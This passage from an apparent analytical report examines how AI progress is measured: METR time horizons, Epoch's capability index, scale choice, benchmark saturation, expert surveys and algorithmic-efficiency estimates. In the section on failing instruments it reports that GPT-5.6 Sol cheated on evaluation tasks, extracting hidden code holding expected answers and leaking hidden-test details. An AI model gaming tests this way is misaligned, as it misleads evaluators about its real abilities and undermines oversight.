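| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
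| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The last column extrapolates each rate from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, to a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of work. The interval around the middle figure, 107 to 161 days, excludes the long-run doubling time, so horizons probably started to grow faster at some point after 2019. How much faster is uncertain, because the new measurements include only 11 models that set a record when they came out, and METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

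The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. The new one lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It later found an error in how it fitted the curves, and correcting it in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

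On Epoch's index, the best score has risen by a nearly constant 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. That sounds like steady progress, while a quantity that doubles every 89 days sounds like an explosion. Much of the contrast comes from the scales. Ho and colleagues compared models that had both a capability score and a METR horizon and found that

$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

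Adding a fixed amount to *C* multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. If *C* rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles about every four months, close to METR's 131 days. The same models may therefore show "steady" progress on a chart of *C* and "exponential" progress on a chart of the horizon.

There is still disagreement about whether the pace has changed recently. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra had held the record in September with 167, so the best score gained half a year's worth of points in about two months, but one record is not enough to establish a new rate.

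A report on Anthropic from the same month shows how hard it is to tell from a chart whether the pace of progress has changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models had been improving at roughly twice their earlier speed. On Anthropic's own benchmark index the factor was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart with different models left out and found that a one-off jump at the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the points quite well. A jump could come from one unusually large model, whereas a steeper slope would keep adding to the lead. METR had rejected a jump alone, but it also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

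### A scale without a natural unit

AI capability has no unit like the metre, so no one can check that equal increases in a score represent equal increases in capability. This limits what anyone can say about whether progress is accelerating. Epoch AI itself calls a value on its index, taken alone, "an abstract number".

If the best models of four successive years have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. Squaring the numbers keeps the models in the same order but gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, with yearly gains of 3, 5 and 7, so progress appears to speed up. Taking square roots of the original numbers also preserves the order, but makes progress appear to slow down.

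One might hope that benchmark scores would show which scale is right. They can't. Replace each capability by *X* = e^*C* and each difficulty by *Y* = e^*D*. Epoch's formula becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + (Y/X)^{\alpha}},$$

and gives exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. On the original scale the best models gain 0.55 each year. On the new one *X* grows by 73% each year, so each year's gain is 73% larger than the last. No benchmark result can favour one scale over the other, because both fit all of them equally well.

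Ho and colleagues discuss a milder version of the problem. Their formula fits equally well if one adds a constant to all capabilities and difficulties, or multiplies them by a constant and divides the slopes by it. They fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, this keeps a straight line straight. Choosing between *C* and *X* can change whether the line is straight, and the case for *C* is that it is simple.

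Some facts hold on every scale. One is the date on which a model first reached a given level. The size of a sudden break also holds. If *g* is a smooth rescaling, the chain rule gives the speed on the new scale as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(C) = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}.$$

*C* is almost the same just before and just after the break, so *g*′(*C*) cancels from the ratio of the two speeds. A pace that doubles overnight therefore doubles on every smooth scale. Epoch dates such a break to April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster. This is better evidence of acceleration than any gradual bend in a curve. METR's comparison for Anthropic compares an average over 19 months with an average over the following year. The models were much stronger in the second period, so part of the factor of 1.9 depends on the scale.

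The time horizon has the same problem, even though it is measured in minutes. Nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from 100 hours to 200. If it is, the logarithm is the right scale and progress has been steady. If each extra hour counts the same, progress has accelerated enormously. METR reports that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line does, but this only describes how the horizon in minutes has grown, not how much progress each extra minute represents.

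*AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI has suggested another measure of progress, the perplexity of its base models, which are the models before developers train them to be useful assistants. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token in a text, expressed roughly as the number of equally likely options. It is exactly defined, but a fall from 10 to 9 and a fall from 3 to 2 need not be equal progress in anything people care about.

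For someone drafting limits on AI, the scale problem is often less serious than it sounds. A government that wants to act before models can break into hospital networks needs to know when they will be able to, and that date is the same on every scale. The choice of scale becomes a problem when someone argues that AI needs ever tighter limits because progress in general is accelerating.

### Where the instruments fail

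In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others its trial submissions included code that revealed details of the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

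Counting such a run as a failure lowers the horizon, and counting it as a success raises it. Either choice is defensible, because the model did not do the work but might have been able to. The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to about 20 months of progress. METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust.

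Sol was also too strong for the tests. METR warns that its values above 16 hours are unreliable because few tasks in the suite are long enough. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026), it used five hand-picked tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

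Test results also depend on the harness, the software that passes a benchmark's tasks to a model and carries out its moves. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 99.9% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the higher score came from a harness with features specific to OpenAI, and the lower one from the neutral harness that works for every developer. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher one may be closer to what a determined user could get out of Astra. A trend line that mixes the two kinds of score will show jumps in ability that didn't happen.

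The harness does not always matter so much. METR changed its testing software in January 2026 and ran five models on both versions. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 minutes on the old software to 270 on the new, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 122 to 164. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

Some test items are faulty. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of another 40, about a third of the suite in total, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. If the answer key is wrong on one question in ten, a perfect model scores about 90%, so progress seems to stall there. Tasks that a model can pass by cheating instead make progress look faster than it is.

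Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, contained many errors and quickly became too easy for the best models. When Epoch released its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Ho and colleagues still counted it among the hardest benchmarks that December. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. By September, 14 months after the hardest tier's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of that tier, leaving it nearly useless for measuring further progress.

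Benchmarks generally saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, within one to three years according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Epoch's formula shows what that costs. If *s* is a model's score, a small gain in capability raises it at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dC} = \alpha\, s\,(1-s).$$

The score rises with ability at a rate of 0.25α when it is at 50% and about 0.01α when it is at 99%, so the same small gain in ability moves the score about 25 times less at 99%. Benchmark designers can't avoid this entirely. As *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, a test with 1,000 equally hard questions measures a narrow range of ability precisely. If the designer spreads the same number of questions over many levels of difficulty, each level has few questions and chance affects the result more.

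Combining benchmarks helps only while some of them are still hard. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them, and scores that low barely change with difficulty. The index is therefore least certain at its top end, where people look for acceleration.

### Asking the experts

One can also ask specialists how far their field has come. Starting in about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. Most said 10% or less, and almost none had noticed the pace increasing. At 5 to 10% every twenty years, the rest would take roughly two to four centuries.

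Hanson's question has an advantage over the usual one about when human-level AI will arrive, because the respondents had watched those twenty years themselves. But "10% of the distance" assumes that they know where the end is and that each tenth is equally long, which is the same scale problem as before. His sample was also very small. In 2012 neural networks were just starting to take over much of the field, so twenty years of experience with other methods was a poor guide to the next ten.

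In 2016, AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, put a similar question to a much larger group. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), asked researchers whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers. Of those who responded, 67% said the second half and 10% said the first. But the median career was only six years long, so the typical respondent was comparing two recent three-year periods.

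A later AI Impacts survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, shows how unstable such opinions are. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the answer had been 2060. The wording of the question made a bigger difference, because the 2023 researchers gave 2116 when asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so at least one of the two 2023 answers is far off.

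The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks its panel about nearer-term, more specific outcomes. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. One forecaster gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Early in 2026 the forecaster guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15 hours. A month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By May, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

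These errors count against using expert opinion to measure the pace of AI research, but they were all measured against benchmarks. An expert who predicts a low score and a small effect on real work may be right about the effect even if the score turns out to be high. Checking this requires knowing how well benchmark scores reflect real work.

### Whether agreement makes up for the flaws

Defenders of these measures can accept all the flaws described so far and still argue that the results agree. Horizons and index scores both rise year after year, even though METR's times come from people and Epoch's difficulties come from the scores themselves. If each measure had its own unrelated errors, they would be unlikely to agree by chance. Defenders can also argue that an error in the level matters little. Kwa and colleagues note that a tenfold error in every horizon would shift the forecast dates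 without changing the slope. At one doubling every seven months, the shift would be a little under two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

The results consistently show that AI systems improved between 2019 and 2026. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, such as using a computer's menus and windows or driving a car. It found similar exponential growth at very different levels, though from weaker data. Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks for "messiness", for instance whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both.

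The measures agree less on the rate. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that people had underestimated how long SWE-bench's easier repairs would take someone new to the code. A government can't use measures that differ by a factor of two on the same models to work out whether it has three years or a year and a half to prepare.

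The measures are also less independent than they look. Capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, but almost any two things that grow over the same years will correlate strongly. Ho and colleagues also chose the numbers in their conversion formula to match METR's data. The typical figure for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have. The matching change of pace around 2024 is stronger evidence than the correlation, since a shared upward trend would not produce it. But both measures rely on tasks that a computer can score, and developers train models intensively on such tasks. A real gain on those tasks would raise both measures even if models had learned little else.

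METR has started to test that possibility. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments. These results come from a single date, so they show a gap between the two kinds of work but not whether it is closing.

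Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap is large and growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared horizons inferred from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed fixed, they would amount to a delay of about 20 months, assuming horizons double every four months, and the argument about slopes would still hold. Naam says the ratios are growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

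Whether the pace looks slow depends partly on the success rate one chooses. A METR-style curve fitted to the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. That calculation uses only two groups of tasks, and staff may have handed over harder jobs as the models improved. Still, it suggests that both sides could be reading the evidence correctly, because models may be getting much better at sometimes completing long jobs but only slightly better at completing short ones reliably. In METR's original tests, the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

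## Measuring progress by the computing a fixed result needs

Compute has a natural unit, unlike a benchmark score, so one way to measure progress is to fix a level of performance and track how much less compute each year's methods need to reach it. Suppose the smallest training run to score 60% on some test took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and 10²³ in 2025. Methods then became ten times as efficient in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. This is the growth of *A*, the algorithmic efficiency in the simple model of effective compute. The word "algorithmic" is loose, because better training data also lowers the compute that a result needs.

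### From six domains to language models

An early study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware in areas including chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers and some machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. They came mostly in small steps, so progress was fairly smooth over the years.

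In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that the measured saving depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Newer methods seem to save little if an old method can reach the target with some extra compute, but an enormous amount if the target is so hard that the old method may never reach it with any realistic amount of compute.

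The usual figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured performance by loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Loss depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. In the paper's model, better methods in year *Y* have the same effect as a larger model and a longer text:

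$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{P}{(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)})^{p}} + \frac{Q}{(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)})^{q}}.$$

*E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Each year, a developer can shrink *N* by a factor of e^*a* and *D* by a factor of e^*b* and still get the same loss. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(*a*+*b*) a year. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to three, and the interval corresponds to reductions of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

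The formula assumes a constant rate of progress and that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, although some have better methods than others. The Epoch AI newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's argument that assuming equal methods could distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

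### Sixfold or sixtyfold

Estimates that include models from 2023 to 2025 are higher. In the December 2025 paper that combined many benchmarks into one capability score, Ho and colleagues also estimated efficiency. They assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b,$$

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Models that a developer trains with one recipe at several sizes share the same *b*, so comparing them gives *k*. Ho and colleagues had three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays fixed while *b* rises by that much, ln *F* can fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, and e^1.77 is about six. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell sixfold a year.

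The three families give different values of *k*. The estimated yearly gain is about fourfold using LLaMA 2, fivefold using LLaMA and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, extra compute raised capability less, so the calculation attributes more of the field's improvement to methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

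Later that month, Scher (2025), a researcher at MIRI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used compute estimates from Epoch and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, he identified every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted showed a 57-fold yearly fall, which the title rounds to 60.

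The individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with an estimated fraction of the compute, but methods had not become ten times better in that week. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which compounds to a 244-million-fold gain over a year. Such outliers affect the average more than the median. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1 model, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

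Scher's own best guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic called the method unreliable but expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model, to fall about 13-fold within a year. Epoch's newsletter guessed about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and said the guess might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Forecasters often want to know instead how far beyond today's best models better methods would take a developer with no extra compute. Measuring that directly would require training a very large model with old methods, which hardly anyone pays to do.

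Distillation shows why the two rates can differ. To distil a model, a developer trains a smaller model on its outputs. Epoch's newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT using 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. The gain is real for a small group copying an existing capability, but distillation doesn't help a developer trying to exceed the best existing model, because there is no stronger model to copy. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models, while Scher kept them. Excluding them is hard because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

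Estimates also depend on whose models they include. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. If both falls took the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, the annual rates are about sixfold and sixtyfold. These happen to match the two headline figures, but here the test and period are the same and only the list of developers differs.

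Average progress was slower. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of 7.5 over the period. The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, though part of that lead may be because its Phi models learned largely from text written by other models. Even within one company, a model in the top tenth for efficiency got at least 41 times as much out of its compute as one in the bottom tenth.

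Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. This seems to conflict with Ho and colleagues' result that better methods would add 0.3 a year to capability at constant compute, more than half of the total gain of 0.55. The choice of starting point explains some of the conflict. The top model in Mertens and colleagues' first period is Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already out, and they count a nearly 5,000-fold rise in compute from there to GPT-4.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth for the largest models at about fivefold a year, or about 25-fold in two years. Starting from a model well behind the leaders makes compute look more important than it was for the leaders.

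Tests also introduce errors. The Artificial Analysis index includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Old models score badly on these tasks, so newer methods seem to save more compute than they do. Developers exaggerate the saving further when they tune models to well-known benchmarks.

Newer models also do more computing when they answer, which accounts for part of the reduction in training compute. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that this cost about $38 instead of $3.40.

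Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets three popular figures side by side, with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. The first is the estimate for training compute by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third comes from the prices customers pay to use open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Only the first is a measurement of how fast the compute needed for training is falling.

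Much of what these studies call better algorithms may be better data. Beren Millidge, in an essay discussed in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement left after accounting for compute. Developers used to train on raw web pages, and now they filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two sources. They changed the model design from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the data from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, drawn from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to a much larger and better-filtered collection from 2025. Data accounted for most of the gain, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to control the spread of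 efficient methods, because a company can keep a dataset secret more easily than an idea that can be explained in a paragraph.

### A contest on one machine

A public contest avoids most of these problems. According to the rules reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, entrants must train a model with 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on a web-text collection called FineWeb. Every run uses one machine with eight H100 chips, and the shortest time wins. The target, data and hardware never change, and the programs are public, so others can rerun a record.

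In May 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy provided the starting point, a copy of GPT-2 that trained in 45 minutes. The next record, 31.4 minutes, came from modernising the design and adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time was down to three minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over about three months.

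The gain came from several ideas, none of which produced most of it. Entrants adopted rotary position encodings, a way to represent each token's position in a text, and Muon, a new rule for updating the parameters. They limited how much preceding text the model could use early in training and raised the limit later. They also did some of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which H100s process faster. That last change saves time without removing any operations, so the record times measure efficiency on one kind of chip rather than a pure saving in FLOP.

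Going from 45 minutes to three in about eight months is a fifteenfold gain, a rate of over fiftyfold a year. But the starting recipe was largely from 2019 and some of the improvements were already known, so part of the gain came from five years of other people's work. Spread over the time since GPT-2's release in February 2019, the total 19-fold gain is about 1.6-fold a year. That figure leaves out gains from better data, because Karpathy's version already used it.

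In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy also puts the cost of training the full-size GPT-2 at about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run and about $73 for his own, which scored higher. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware became cheaper. The efficiency of small models therefore seems to have improved much more slowly than estimates for recent large models would suggest.

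### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce piece by piece the total gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found for 2012 to 2023. They ran ablations, removing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested the units' response function, the position encoding, the rescaling of signals between layers, the learning-rate schedule and the rule for updating parameters. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

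The savings also overlapped, so the combined gain was smaller than the individual gains suggested. Multiplying those gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token raises the total to about 76-fold. That is still about 290 times smaller than the historical estimate.

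To close the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes. They compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an earlier network that reads a text one token at a time. At a modest level of performance the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a more demanding one 29 times less. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *F*^(−*p*) for the LSTM and *F*^(−*q*) for the transformer, with *q* larger than *p*. To match a transformer trained with compute *F*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *F*^(*q*/*p*), so that

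$$\text{saving} \propto F^{\,q/p-1}.$$

The saving keeps growing as developers spend more. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, gives these totals:

| Change | Compute saved at the 2023 scale | Share of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
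| All other changes examined | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second change is in how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. A 2020 rule favoured large models trained on relatively little text, and a 2022 correction called for increasing both together. The first two changes both save more at larger scale, and together they make up 88% of the total.

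The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which old method is used for comparison. A developer who used the same modern transformer every year and only increased the compute would appear to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM. The same developer would show no growth when compared with a plain transformer, because the modern transformer is twice as efficient at every level of compute.

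These results rest on small experiments. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the table extends the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. A better-tuned LSTM could have a different slope. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, but the total is much less certain. The study also stops in 2023. According to Epoch's newsletter, models have since improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

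If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, *A* and *C* in the simple model are not independent. Freezing compute would also remove the part of efficiency growth that comes from using old ideas on a larger scale. Efficiency estimates made at the frontier would overstate the benefit of better methods to someone with a few chips.

### How much computing it takes to find a better method

Research into more efficient methods also uses compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that went into the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute used doubled every year. But half of the 36 would still have been possible with only eight H100s, the hardware used in the speed contest.

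The contest supports the second finding. Karpathy writes that many of the improvements in his cheap GPT-2 run originated in the contest, although his run took about three hours rather than the contest's two minutes. So some methods found on a tiny model carry over to a larger one.

But counting innovations treats them all as equally valuable. If two changes account for most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues calculate, the half that needs only eight chips could include both of them or neither. Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A method whose advantage grows with compute may instead look worthless in a small test, so researchers can need a large run to recognise its value.

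A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because they depended on trial and error that published papers leave out. Barnett's list can't settle this because it shows what successful methods took to develop, but their developers worked in a field where thousands of others were running experiments and reporting what failed.

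### From research input to efficiency

Economists describe how research turns into progress with an idea-production equation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies one to AI. In its simplest form, with *R* for research input such as skilled people and the compute for their experiments, the growth rate of efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

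θ is a constant. The exponent λ lies between zero and one, and is below one if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

Suppose efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be too, and the growth of *R*^λ has to cancel the growth of *A*^β exactly. This gives

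$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of } A)}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of } R)}.$$

If research input doubles every year, threefold growth in efficiency implies a ratio of ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6, and sixfold growth implies 2.6. The ratio determines how fast research has to expand to keep the pace steady. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(β/λ) times as much research input, which is 55% more if the ratio is 1.6 and 31% more if it is 2.6. The error in measuring efficiency therefore carries straight through to the conclusion about research, as does any error in measuring research input:

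| Yearly growth of efficiency | Ratio if research input grows 1.5-fold | Ratio if it doubles | Ratio if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Research input is no easier to measure than efficiency. If efficiency grows threefold a year and research input is measured by the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI says has grown 3.3-fold a year, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 0.9. If input is measured by the number of published papers, which rose only 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024, the ratio is 13. Neither is a good measure of research effort, and the equation can't be used to determine which is worse.

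Whether the ratio is above or below one matters greatly if AI systems come to supply the research input. Tadepalli's central estimate for the corresponding quantity is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the model's results.

If research input had been doubling every year and then stopped growing, the growth rate of efficiency would halve in 1.4/λ years, or about 17 months if no work is duplicated (λ = 1). This result doesn't depend on the disputed rate of progress, since it holds whether efficiency had been growing threefold or sixfold a year. Five years after the freeze, methods that had been improving threefold a year would be about 11 times as efficient as when it began, compared with 243 times if the old trend had continued.

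### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Across computer science as a whole, signs that algorithms were getting harder to discover and improve appeared decades ago. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, tracked families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones. Both rates fell in later decades. Some algorithms had already reached the theoretical limit and could not be improved further. In other families, people may have made the easy improvements first.

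The speed contest shows a similar slowdown on a small scale. Entrants cut the time by a factor of 15 in the first eight months and by a factor of 1.3 in the following nine. Tadepalli gives examples from larger models of improvements that developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

However, a fixed task is bound to show this pattern, and AI researchers keep changing their tasks. In late 2024, developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch's newsletter cites an estimate that, on some science and mathematics tests, this improved results as much as using about ten times the training compute would have, though each answer took more computing. Someone who followed only the older kind of training would have missed this gain. New areas like this can keep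 the overall rate of progress up even while each area gets harder.

The long-run efficiency figures can't show whether the overall search is getting harder. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed a constant rate, so their model would not have revealed a slowdown. The result also depends on whether gains that grow with scale are counted. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year, which gives a ratio λ/β of about 1.1 if research input doubled yearly. Counting only the changes that save the same amount at every scale leaves 2.6-fold in eleven years, or 9% a year, and a ratio of about one eighth. The ratio should lie between these two, because the lower one leaves out the invention of the transformer, which was research, and the higher one credits research with much of the transformer's later advantage, which came from larger budgets.

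## How much of AI research is done by AI, and whether that speeds it up

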